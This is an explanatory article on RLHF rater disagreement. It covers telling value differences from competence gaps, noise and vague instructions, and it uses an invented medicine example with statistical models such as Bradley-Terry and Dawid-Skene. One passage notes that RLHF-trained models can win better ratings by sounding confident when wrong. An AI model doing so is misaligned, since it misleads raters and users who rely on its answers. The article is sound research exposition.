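# Telling value disagreement from competence gaps among human feedback raters

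## Why do raters disagree, and why does the cause matter?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use people's judgements of the models' outputs to train and test the models. The people who compare, score or label these outputs are called raters, annotators, labellers or graders. Raters often disagree. In three early projects at OpenAI and Anthropic, they agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). Two raters choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time.

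Raters may disagree because they want different things from a model, know different amounts about the subject, make careless mistakes, or read the instructions differently. How a developer should respond depends on the cause.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. In the simplest version, a language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one, which is called a preference comparison. If several raters judged the same pair, the developer merges their choices, often by majority vote. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses that raters picked. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm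 makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. The price is that the reward model has to infer quality from choices alone. The standard tool for that is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

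$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B for prompt x, and r is a hidden score, or utility, for each response. If the scores are equal, raters split evenly. If they differ by 1, about 73% of raters choose the higher-scoring response, and if they differ by 3, about 95% do. Adding the same amount to both scores changes no prediction, because only the gap matters. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, uses the same formula.

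No symbol in the formula stands for the rater. As Liu and colleagues put it, the model implicitly treats all raters as sharing one preference mechanism, so the only room it has for disagreement is chance. Suppose six of ten raters choose A. Fitted to that pair alone, the score gap is ln(6/4), or about 0.41, which describes ten interchangeable people who would each choose A with probability 0.6. The gap would be the same 0.41 if six of them would choose A every time anyone asked and the other four would always choose B. Majority voting before training loses even the 0.41, because a six-to-four pair then carries the same label as a unanimous one. (Some newer models do have a separate parameter for each rater.)

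### Ten raters and a medicine

In an invented example, a patient who has taken a medicine for a year and feels fine asks whether they can stop. Response A tells the patient to keep taking it and to see the doctor who prescribed it. Response B explains what the medicine does and what the patient might gain or lose by stopping, and adds that a patient who decides to stop can do so today. Six raters choose A and four choose B.

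Perhaps everything in both responses is true, and all ten raters know it. Six of them think a chatbot should steer patients back to their doctors, and four think informed adults should decide for themselves. This is value disagreement, because it would remain even if the raters knew the same facts, understood the task the same way and made no mistakes.

Now suppose that stopping this medicine overnight is dangerous, so the last sentence of B is false. Six raters know this and choose A. The other four don't, and prefer B for its fuller explanation. This split comes from a competence gap, a difference in knowledge or skill that makes one rater more likely than another to be right on a question with a correct answer. The better-informed raters may also be the minority. Suppose instead that the harm comes from staying on the medicine too long, and only four raters, all pharmacists, know this.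 The other six choose A because it sounds prudent, and the majority is wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, gives this as a reason to distrust majority votes on complex tasks, where the true experts may be outnumbered. Models trained with RLHF can make the problem worse by sounding confident when they are wrong, which Casper and colleagues warn can win them better ratings.

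A third possibility is noise, meaning answers that the same rater would not repeat or stand by. Three of the four votes for B might come from people at the end of a long shift who clicked the wrong side or skimmed for reassuring words. If they were asked again in the morning, they would choose A, and the split would be nine to one.

Finally, raters may disagree because of underspecification, which means that the instructions or prompts leave room for several reasonable readings. "Choose the better response" does not specify whom the response should be better for. Six raters might have looked for the response a cautious company would want to publish, and four for the one most useful to this patient. All ten might have agreed if the instruction had been specific. Underspecification is common in real projects. OpenAI told the raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, to make sure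 that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that a rater who reads this cannot tell whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or their own, and he suspects that such vagueness partly explains the low agreement in published work. The item being rated can also lack necessary information. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a post containing a slur that its targets have reclaimed. Nobody can tell whether the post is hate speech without knowing who wrote it. Similarly, the patient in the invented case never told the chatbot the name of the medicine.

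### What each cause calls for

If the raters differ in values, the developer should represent both sides, either by keeping the six-to-four split in the data as a fact about people or by deciding openly whose view will govern. If the cause is a competence gap, the developer should ask someone with the relevant knowledge, here a pharmacist, and give that answer more weight than one vote in ten. If the cause is noise, the developer needs more or cleaner ratings. If the task is underspecified, the developer needs to rewrite it.

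A remedy for one cause of disagreement won't necessarily fix another. Ten thousand extra ratings will average out random clicks, but if most people hold a false belief about a medicine, the extra ratings will only measure that belief more precisely. If the developer hires a pharmacist to settle a disagreement about values, the result will reflect the pharmacist's own values.

Published lists of causes overlap with these four without quite matching them. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, drew on 132 publications and ten interviews with people who run or do labelling work. They name five sources of trouble:

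- error, where the rater did not follow the instructions;
- ambiguity, where the instructions contain too little information;
- impossibility, where the item contains too little;
- subjectivity;
- identity, where the rater is the wrong kind of judge, such as an AI system answering a question about human preferences.

The list omits raters who follow the instructions carefully but don't know the answer. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026), a study of how Americans judge political images, does include unequal competence. It recommends weighting raters by their estimated accuracy wherever a verifiable answer exists.

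The two also disagree about values. Harvey and colleagues suggest reducing subjectivity with better instructions and better answer categories. Sirotkina considers disagreement that follows from people's social identities irreducible, and thinks the right response is to model the whole spread of answers. Both can be right, depending on what the ratings are for, a point that Coyne develops at length. If raters only extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, the designers can settle the disagreement by writing "always refer patients to their doctor" into the guidelines. But if raters stand in for the public, that rule prevents the developer from learning what the public thinks.

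Real disputes often mix the causes. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) sorted disputed labels from a task in which raters mark names in text as people, places or organisations. The hardest call was whether the rater lacked background knowledge or the passage lacked context. Nobody named the medicine, so the same question arises when a rater misses the danger in response B. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how raters read the responses they compared, describes a similar difficulty in preference comparisons, where differing opinions, low confidence and uneven quality are hard to tell apart.

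### Two opposite mistakes

A developer who treats value disagreement as error discards the minority's preferences. If six raters prefer sending patients to the doctor and four don't, the reward model learns to score that advice as better. If the same kinds of people are outvoted in a thousand comparisons in a row, the finished model won't reflect their preferences at all. Raters can also lose pay. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers mistook low agreement for error, rejected the work of large numbers of raters and refused to pay them, although low agreement on that scale more likely pointed to ambiguous or impossible tasks.

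The opposite mistake, treating errors as differences in values, teaches the model falsehoods. "You can stop today" is recorded in the data as the outlook of 40% of people, and a model trained to respect every outlook will give that advice to some patients. Sirotkina describes the harm as needless complexity and the risk of modelling noise as perspective. That seems too mild when the factual question is whether a medicine is safe to stop.

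For decades researchers mostly risked mistaking differences in values for rater error. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates one true answer for each item along with each rater's error rates. Xu and Jurgens trace a family of models to it, all of which assume that disagreement comes from unreliable raters. Doubts grew in the 2010s as labelling moved from grammar to social questions. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) attributed some disputes over hate speech and emotion to the raters' value systems. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) used the term "human label variation" for plausible disagreement, as distinct from slips of attention. She sorted existing methods into those that resolve the variation and those that embrace it, and noted that separating error from signal remained a challenge. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*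 (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) goes further, arguing that developers should preserve such variation as an end in itself because it embodies the plurality of human values.

Under that position, the second mistake is the main concern. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, object to keeping every answer because some noise is always present. They propose placing each task on a scale by how much of the disagreement is noise and how much is signal. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so disagreement there is noise. Recognising sexist language draws on people's own beliefs and experience, so much of the disagreement is signal. The scale is useful, but it sorts whole tasks, and a single task can produce both kinds of disagreement. In the medicine comparison, raters may disagree about the fact of whether a patient can safely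 stop overnight, and also about the value question of how far a chatbot should defer to the patient.

### What agreement statistics measure

The usual check on a set of ratings is how well the raters agree. Suppose two raters each label ten medical responses as safe or unsafe. They agree that seven are safe and one is unsafe. They disagree on the other two, and each rater labels a different one safe.

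Raw agreement is the share of matching labels, 8 out of 10, or 80%. That flatters the raters, because each of them says "safe" eight times in ten and they would often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The agreement to expect by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 for "safe" plus 0.2 × 0.2 for "unsafe", which makes 0.68, and

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38$$

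where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the chance agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Carletta, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), urged language researchers to adopt it because the raw percentages they reported were impossible to interpret. By a common convention, values above 0.8 count as good and values between 0.68 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions, so 0.38 fails.

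The intraclass correlation does a similar job for numerical scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance: how much of the spread in scores comes from real differences between the items. Its simplest version compares the mean square between items (MSB) with the mean square within items (MSW), for k raters. Writing "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0, purely to reuse the same ten responses, gives an MSB of 0.244 and an MSW of 0.100:

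$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MSB - MSW}{MSB + (k-1)\,MSW} = \frac{0.244 - 0.100}{0.244 + 0.100} \approx 0.42$$

Comparing two versions of the intraclass correlation can expose a rater who is consistently harsher than the rest. If one rater scores every response exactly one point below the other, the version that measures consistency equals 1, while the one that measures absolute agreement is lower. The gap shows only that one rater is stricter, which could come from stricter values or from misreading the scale.

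Kappa has the same limitation because it is calculated only from the counts, which here are seven, one and two. In the two disputed responses, one rater may have missed a dangerous claim, thought patients were entitled to hear it, pressed the wrong key, or taken "safe" to mean safe for the company. Whichever of these caused the disagreement, the counts are the same and kappa is 0.38.

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either, because raters can all misread a concept in the same way. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose designers sought high agreement on categories of television violence. They achieved it, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. In *Different Tastes of Entities*, raters of Bavarian texts agreed more than 85% of the time on which words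 formed a name, yet rater error accounted for 67.2% of the disputed labels, compared with 10.5% in the English texts.

Agreement is the wrong measure for some purposes. Coyne accepts it as a measure when raters are tracking facts or the designers' wishes. When raters represent a population, he argues, nobody should expect them to agree, and a low kappa may accurately reflect disagreement in that population.

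Many preference datasets don't allow even this much analysis. Xu and colleagues complain that major public ones have a single rater per comparison or publish only a merged label. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that no two raters judge the same item in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with many models, because each conversation has one participant. MultiPref is an exception. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons, and their separate votes are public.

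## Can the votes alone show whether raters differ in values or competence?

Votes can show whether raters differ in values or competence only when combined with assumptions or other evidence. Individual votes, such as those MultiPref publishes, are more useful than a merged label, but very different groups of raters can cast exactly the same votes.

### Four populations with the same split

Suppose a developer shows one comparison to a large pool of raters, takes one vote from each, and finds that 60% chose A and 40% chose B. At least four kinds of population would produce this result:

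- (a) Everyone slightly prefers A. The preference is so weak that each rater picks A only 60% of the time.
- (b) 60% of raters firmly want A and 40% firmly want B.
- (c) 20% know that A is right. The other 80% guess, and half of their guesses land on A, which adds 40%.
- (d) 20% know that B is right. Three quarters of the others, or 60% of the whole pool, choose A because of a stable misconception. The last 20% choose B for some unrelated reason, such as its friendlier tone.

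In population (a), the model should learn to favour A slightly, and the Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.41 is correct. The raters in (b) disagree about values, so there is no correct answer to learn, and a gap of 0.41 describes none of them because none is close to indifferent. In (c), the model should learn to favour A by a far larger gap, since everyone who knew the answer chose A. In (d), it should learn to favour B, even though most raters chose A.

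More votes won't help distinguish the four cases. In each, about 600 of 1,000 raters will choose A, with a standard deviation of about 15 across samples.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' answers but is missing from the training data. This includes both differing preferences and seemingly irrational behaviour, so it covers all four populations. The paper proves that standard preference learning merges hidden contexts by a voting rule called Borda count, which ranks each response by how often it would beat the alternatives, regardless of the reasons behind the votes.

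Votes also don't show how strongly people hold their views, even if every rater is well informed. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example with three equally large groups judging summaries. The first group strongly favours long summaries, scoring long ones 4, medium 1 and short 0. The second gives the reverse scores, and the third mildly favours medium summaries (1 for medium, 0 for the rest). On average, long and short summaries score 1.33 and medium ones score 1. Yet under the Bradley-Terry formula, medium summaries win about 50.3% of the votes against either rival, and Direct Preference Optimization trains the model to favour them.

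Shirali and colleagues prove that no quantity of anonymous votes is enough to learn the ranking by average score. They also prove that the estimators behind most practical methods cannot recover how widely preferences vary between raters. (Averaging scores across people is a contestable way to settle a value disagreement, and they call the choice a social and policy question.)

### Consistency and utility

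The problem is the same for a single rater. Give rater i a utility u_i for each response and a consistency parameter β_i:

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[u_i(A) - u_i(B)]\big)$$

When β_i = 0, the rater picks at random. When β_i is large and positive, the rater almost always picks the response with the higher utility. A rater with a negative β_i tends to pick the response that serves their own aims worse.

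Only the product of β_i and the utility gap affects the rater's choices. If a rater chooses A 60% of the time, the product is 0.41. The rater could be careful with a weak preference (β = 1, gap 0.41) or careless with a strong one (β = 0.1, gap 4.1). The rater could even prefer B but tend to misjudge which response is which (β = −1, gap −0.41).

More comparisons by the same rater do not separate the rater's utilities from β_i. Multiplying all the utilities by any nonzero number c and dividing β_i by c leaves every predicted choice the same. With enough comparisons, a developer can learn that the rater cares twice as much about one difference as about another, but cannot determine β_i.

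The most troublesome value of c is −1. Suppose two raters pick opposite responses in every comparison. They may both be competent but want opposite things, or they may want the same thing and one of them is reliably wrong about which response provides it. The formula gives identical probabilities in both cases.

The usual way around this problem is to assume that all raters share one utility. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption to estimate item scores and rater competence together. Its competence scale runs from 1 for an ideal rater, through 0 for one who answers at random, to −1 for an adversarial one. Multiplying every score by a constant and dividing every competence by it still leaves the predicted votes unchanged, so the paper fixes the average and overall size of the scores by convention. That is harmless because doubling every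 score doesn't change the ranking, but reversing every score would reverse it.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, show that if all raters share a utility and the comparisons overlap enough to link all the raters and items, the votes determine the scores and each rater's consistency, except for a shift, a scale and a common sign. Both signs fit the votes equally well, so the one their procedure finds depends on its starting point and on which raters are in the majority. In simulations from a neutral start, it found the right sign in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who tended to prefer the worse option, but never did so with one reliable rater and three opposed ones. When the panel with three reliable raters started from a large random guess instead, only 36% of runs found the right sign.

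This has a bad consequence for populations (b) and (d). Suppose the two camps in (b) oppose each other over a thousand comparisons. A developer who assumes a shared utility will estimate competence near 1 for the majority and near −1 for the minority. Every vote the minority casts for B then counts as evidence for A, which is worse for them than losing a majority vote. In (d), if the misconception affects most comparisons, the raters who know the answer receive the negative estimate.

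Estimators for large pools of raters refine this idea, but they still need assumptions about what the raters have in common. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets consistency vary with known information about each rater but assumes the same underlying reward for everyone. If raters from different backgrounds want different things, this can only show up as a difference in consistency.

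### Behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

A better formula than Bradley-Terry would not solve the problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result about inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what people want from what they do. The result holds even when the observer has far more information than a set of votes and knows the person's complete policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation.

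The model of the person has two parts. A reward function R specifies what the person wants. A planner p turns R into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. For raters, value disagreement belongs in R and competence gaps belong in p. A pair of p and R explains the person's behaviour, given by the policy π, if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem says that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. So a rater who picked response B in the medicine example may know the facts and value patients' independence. The rater may instead value patients' safety and not know that stopping is dangerous, or want patients to come to harm and know how to cause it. With a suitable planner, each of these explanations fits that choice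 and everything else the rater will ever do.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data, can still leave us with a useless one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R. By this measure, one of the simplest explanations describes a person who wants nothing and acts out π by rote. Another describes a person who at every moment wants to do exactly what they are doing. A third describes a person who wants to avoid everything they do and always fails. The program for each is little more than a description of π, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, because running any successful explanation produces π.

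A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. They have a stronger argument about opposite rewards. If the reward function in any sensible pair (p, R) is reversed and the planner reverses it back, the new pair, (−p, −R), predicts the same behaviour. It is also only slightly longer, provided that the programming language can express a reversal briefly. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish people who want something from people who want its opposite and always choose wrongly.

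Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show that the same action can fit opposite goals. Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Her cards suggest that she will probably win, but Bob's confident manner suggests that she will probably lose. She may want the money and trust the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and trust his manner. An observer could try to tell which by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret such behaviour are already making many assumptions about one another.

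The result still leaves room for progress. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will resolve the remaining ambiguity. Common sense supplies some of these assumptions, and it rules out the theory that raters want to hurt patients. It's much less help in deciding whether a rater values independence or hasn't heard about the danger, which is what a developer needs to know.

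Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether modest assumptions are enough. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That alone doesn't solve the problem of opposites, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. They then tried to infer the goals of simulated agents that moved around a small grid and had biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence.

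Shah and colleagues found that learning an agent's biases could give better inferences than assuming the wrong ones. But learning them required using a neural network as an approximate planner, which lost much more accuracy than learning the biases gained. They recommend a middle ground between learning biases from data and building in the known ones.

Both added assumptions have counterparts in rating work. The counterpart of "close to optimal" is the assumption that raters lean towards the right answer overall, which is true in population (c) and false in (d). The counterpart of knowing what the person wants in some tasks is a set of reference items, whose correct answers the developer knows independently of the raters. If the developer can assume that everyone is trying to answer these items correctly, wrong answers suggest a lack of competence (or a slip).

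### When raters agree for opposite reasons

Unanimous votes can also hide a disagreement in values. Suppose response A urges a patient to stay on a medicine and response B urges the patient to stop. Rater 1 wants patients to stay on it and thinks 80% of them do what a chatbot tells them. Rater 2 wants patients to stop and thinks only 20% do what a chatbot tells them, while the other 80% do the opposite out of irritation. Both raters therefore vote for A.

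Each rater assigns a utility of 1 to the outcome they want and 0 to the other. Rater 1 expects a utility of 0.8 from response A and 0.2 from response B. Rater 2, who thinks most patients told to stay on the medicine will stop, expects the same utilities. Both therefore choose A by the same margin, even though they have opposite beliefs and values.

People can agree on a choice while differing in both their values and their beliefs about its effects. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the old way of life, and look forward to that. The rest treasure the old way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. Under the Pareto principle, society should adopt any preference that all its members share, but he argues that this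 agreement gives a policymaker no reason either to build the bridge or to oppose it.

New evidence could end this kind of agreement. If a study found that 80% of patients follow a chatbot's advice, Rater 2 would switch to B, and if it found that 80% do the reverse, Rater 1 would switch. But an agreement statistic would still count the pair as a success, and a reward model trained on their votes might favour A in cases where the raters would no longer agree.

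Two raters can agree spuriously without either being careless or irrational. Mongin assumes ideally reflective people who maximise expected utility. In the standard theory, if two such people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, they agree spuriously on infinitely many choices. But the proof covers every conceivable option, so we can infer little from it about how often raters agree spuriously on the pairs they actually see.

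Agreement about facts can also mislead. In another of Mongin's examples, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then says whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who has drawn a white ball expects the other ball to be black, and so says "odd". If both say "odd", both drew white balls, so the number is two, which is even. They agree on a wrong answer even though each reasoned correctly from what they had seen. Two specialists who each know half of a patient's history could make the same mistake.

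### Pooling beliefs and values separately

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) offers a constructive way to deal with spurious unanimity, using the example of a duel. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Both prefer to fight, but each would do so only if he put his chance of winning above five in six, so they cannot both be right. Averaged over the two men, either result of the duel is worth −2, compared with 0 for calling it off.

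Earlier theorems suggested that nobody can combine such preferences fairly. If society must adopt every unanimous preference and also maximise expected utility, in general either one person's beliefs or values dictate society's, or no consistent ranking exists. Gilboa and his co-authors avoid this by requiring society to adopt unanimous preferences only where people's beliefs agree.

In their model, person i has a utility function u_i over outcomes and a probability measure λ_i over states of the world, and society has u_0 and λ_0. An option is a "lottery" if everyone agrees on the probabilities of its outcomes. Their restricted Pareto condition says that if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. Given some technical assumptions about the probabilities, the theorem says that this condition holds if and only if society's beliefs and society's utility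 are each a linear combination of the individuals':

$$\lambda_0 = \sum_i v_i \lambda_i \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i v_i = 1, \qquad u_0 = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

The belief weights v_i and the value weights w_i can differ, so a developer can give a pharmacist's beliefs about a medicine extra weight while counting the pharmacist's values no more than anyone else's. The theorem does not determine what the weights should be, including how much weight an expert deserves. Without further conditions, it even allows negative weights or giving one person all the weight.

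Separate pooling can overturn a unanimous vote. Suppose that six raters think like Rater 1 and four think like Rater 2, so that all ten choose A, and that the four are right about how patients react. The developer counts everyone's values equally, which gives a utility of 0.6 to staying on the medicine and 0.4 to stopping. For beliefs, the developer relies on the four, so the chance that a patient does as told is 20%. Response A is then worth 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44, and response B is worth 0.56. The better response is the one that nobody chose, and the six would have chosen it themselves had they known how patients react. (Whether a chatbot should exploit its users' contrariness is another matter.)

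The theorem assumes that beliefs and utilities are known, but votes between responses don't reveal either. In principle, an ideally rational person's choices among a rich enough set of bets would reveal both. But raters only compare the responses they are given, and the developer is trying to find out, among other things, how rational they are.

Letting raters decline to choose does not remove the problem. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both think that the chance of some event lies between 20% and 80%. A reform would give Ann 30 if the event happens and −70 if it does not, and Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each can point to a probability within the range at which the reform has a positive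 expected payoff. Their shared hesitation is spurious, like the duellists' agreement, because they rely on opposite ends of the range, and the reform averages −20 across the two of them whether or not the event happens.

### Evidence that can separate the causes

A developer who can do more than count votes has several ways to tell the four populations apart.

| Further evidence | (a) Shared weak preference | (b) Two firm camps | (c) A fifth know A is right, the rest guess | (d) A fifth know B is right, most are misled |
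|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same raters again | Everyone wavers | Answers stay the same | A fifth stay the same, the rest waver | Answers stay the same |
| Test raters on related reference items | Scores unrelated to votes | Scores unrelated to votes | The best scorers chose A | The best scorers chose B |
| Tell everyone the relevant facts | Little change | Little change | Guessers move to A | Misled raters move to B |

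Repeat ratings separate stable answers from unstable ones, but they can't distinguish (b) from (d). The method that Shirali and colleagues propose has the same limit. It requires the developer to record which votes came from the same person, so that a model can learn from pairs of judgements by one rater how far individual raters' chances of choosing A vary around the average of 0.6. For the four populations above, the variance would be 0 in (a), 0.04 in (c), and 0.24 in both (b) and (d), because it measures how divided the raters are regardless of the cause.

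*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both the average reward of a response and the spread around that average. Both can be recovered if raters also judge individual responses against two fixed thresholds. The spread shows how much raters disagree, but not whether they differ in values or competence.

To separate (b) from (d), the developer needs evidence about what raters know. Shejole and colleagues say that many platforms test workers on reference items by default, although such items are costly and do not always exist. The developer can also give raters the missing facts, if someone has established them. To detect spurious unanimity, the developer can ask separately about beliefs (how many patients will follow this advice?) and values (what should happen to them?).

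Reference items also depend on the assumption that Shah and colleagues made about similar tasks. A rater's score on these items is evidence of their competence on a disputed comparison only if both draw on the same knowledge. Liu and colleagues warn that the same rater may be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. A pharmacist who answers every question about drug interactions correctly may still be wrong about how patients react to a chatbot's advice.

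## Which statistical models separate a rater's skill from a rater's viewpoint?

A statistical model can separate skill from viewpoint only if it lets raters differ in both. The oldest models of raters, and most of those that researchers now apply to preference data, let raters differ only in skill, so they rate a person with an unusual viewpoint as unskilled. Models with a separate answer key for each group of raters can avoid this mistake, but they still need assumptions, because many combinations of values and competence could produce the same votes.

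### Ten raters, two standards

Suppose ten raters each judge the same ten comparisons. In every comparison, response A advises a patient to see a doctor and response B describes the patient's options.

| Raters | Comparisons 1–3 | Comparisons 4–6 | Comparisons 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | A | B | A |
| 8–10 | A | B | B |

In comparisons 1 to 3, response B is too muddled to use, and in comparisons 4 to 6, response A is too brief to help anyone. In comparisons 7 to 10, both responses are accurate and clear. Raters 1 to 7 think a chatbot should refer patients to doctors whenever it sensibly can, and raters 8 to 10 think it should inform them. No rater guesses or makes careless mistakes, so a good model should identify all ten raters as competent and detect that they use two different standards.

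### One true answer per item

Dawid and Skene's method of 1979 assumes that every item has one true answer, which the developer cannot see. It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer when each answer is true. Write C for these probabilities, so that rater j answers k with probability C_tk when the truth is t, and write π_t for the share of items whose true answer is t. The method then alternates between two steps:

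$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{s} \pi_{s} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{s,\,y_{ij}}} \qquad\qquad C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=k} \gamma_{it}}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

The expectation step, on the left, uses the current confusion matrices to compute γ_it, the probability that t is the true answer to item i given all the votes y_ij. The maximisation step, on the right, uses these probabilities to re-estimate each rater's confusion matrix and sets π_t to the average of γ_it over all items. The two steps repeat until the estimates converge.

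The method can start from the share of votes, which gives answer A a probability of 0.7 in each of comparisons 7 to 10. The expected number of comparisons in which A is the true answer is then 3 + 4 × 0.7 = 5.8. Raters 1 to 7 chose A in all of those, but raters 8 to 10 chose it in only 3 of the 5.8, so the method estimates that each of them misses a true A 48.3% of the time. By the same arithmetic, it estimates that each of raters 1 to 7 misses a true B 28.6% of the time.

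In the next expectation step, a disputed comparison gets a weight of 0.58 × 1⁷ × 0.483³ ≈ 0.065 for A and 0.42 × 0.286⁷ × 1³ ≈ 0.000065 for B. One round has turned a seven-to-three split into odds of about a thousand to one in favor of A. After another round or so, the estimated error rate is zero for raters 1 to 7, while for raters 8 to 10 it is 57% when A is the right answer, which is worse than chance.

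*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the usual case for Dawid-Skene, which is that it beats a majority vote when raters have different patterns of error. That's a good reason to use it where raters really are making errors. But in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), Dawid-Skene treated legitimate disagreement over safety labels as incompetence and concentrated its probability on the label "unsafe". The paper doesn't consider this a failure of the algorithm, because Dawid and Skene designed it to recover a single answer.

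The ten raters' votes do give evidence that the assumption is wrong. Dawid-Skene treats raters' errors as independent given the true answer. If raters 8 to 10 were each choosing B by mistake in 57% of the cases where A is right, the chance that all three would give matching answers in all seven such comparisons would be about 1 in 11,000.

### Ability, difficulty and specialised knowledge

GLAD, a model from 2009, adds the difficulty of the item. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* sets it out, the probability that rater j labels item i correctly is

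$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\alpha_j\, b_i)$$

where α_j is the rater's ability and b_i is positive and larger for easier items. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time on an item with an easiness of 2, and 62% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.25. An ability of 0 means guessing, and a negative one means that the rater is usually wrong.

GLAD gives fairer skill estimates than Dawid-Skene for raters who happened to get the hard items, but it explains the ten raters' answers no better. Its best explanation is that comparisons 7 to 10 are extremely hard, raters 1 to 7 are skilled enough to get them right anyway, and raters 8 to 10 are guessing. If those three raters were guessing, the chance that they would all choose B on all four comparisons would be 1 in 4,096.

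In reward learning, the consistency parameter β corresponds to ability. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) pointed out in *The Expertise Problem* that one β per rater is not enough, because people specialise. They made β depend on the two options being compared, so that it is high inside a rater's field and low outside it.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers with different areas of expertise and trained agents on their comparisons in two standard control tasks. In the first task, making a simulated figure walk, the agent earned an average final reward of 259 over five runs when a random teacher answered each query, and 890 when the teacher with the highest β answered. In the second, balancing a pole on a cart, the reward rose from 396 to 756, though the runs varied widely.

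That is a large gain, but the experiment gave the algorithm each teacher's β, which no developer knows for real people. Daniels-Koch and Freedman left estimating β to future work and expected it to be hard. According to Hosseini and colleagues, later work by Czempin and colleagues (2025) learns the rewards and the raters' expertise together, using a trusted subset of the data.

The 2022 paper defines expertise as the ability to judge reliably according to one's own underlying preferences, which would count all ten raters in the table as experts. But its formula gives every teacher the same reward function, so a teacher with different preferences could appear only as one with a low or negative β.

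### Marking a test without the answer key

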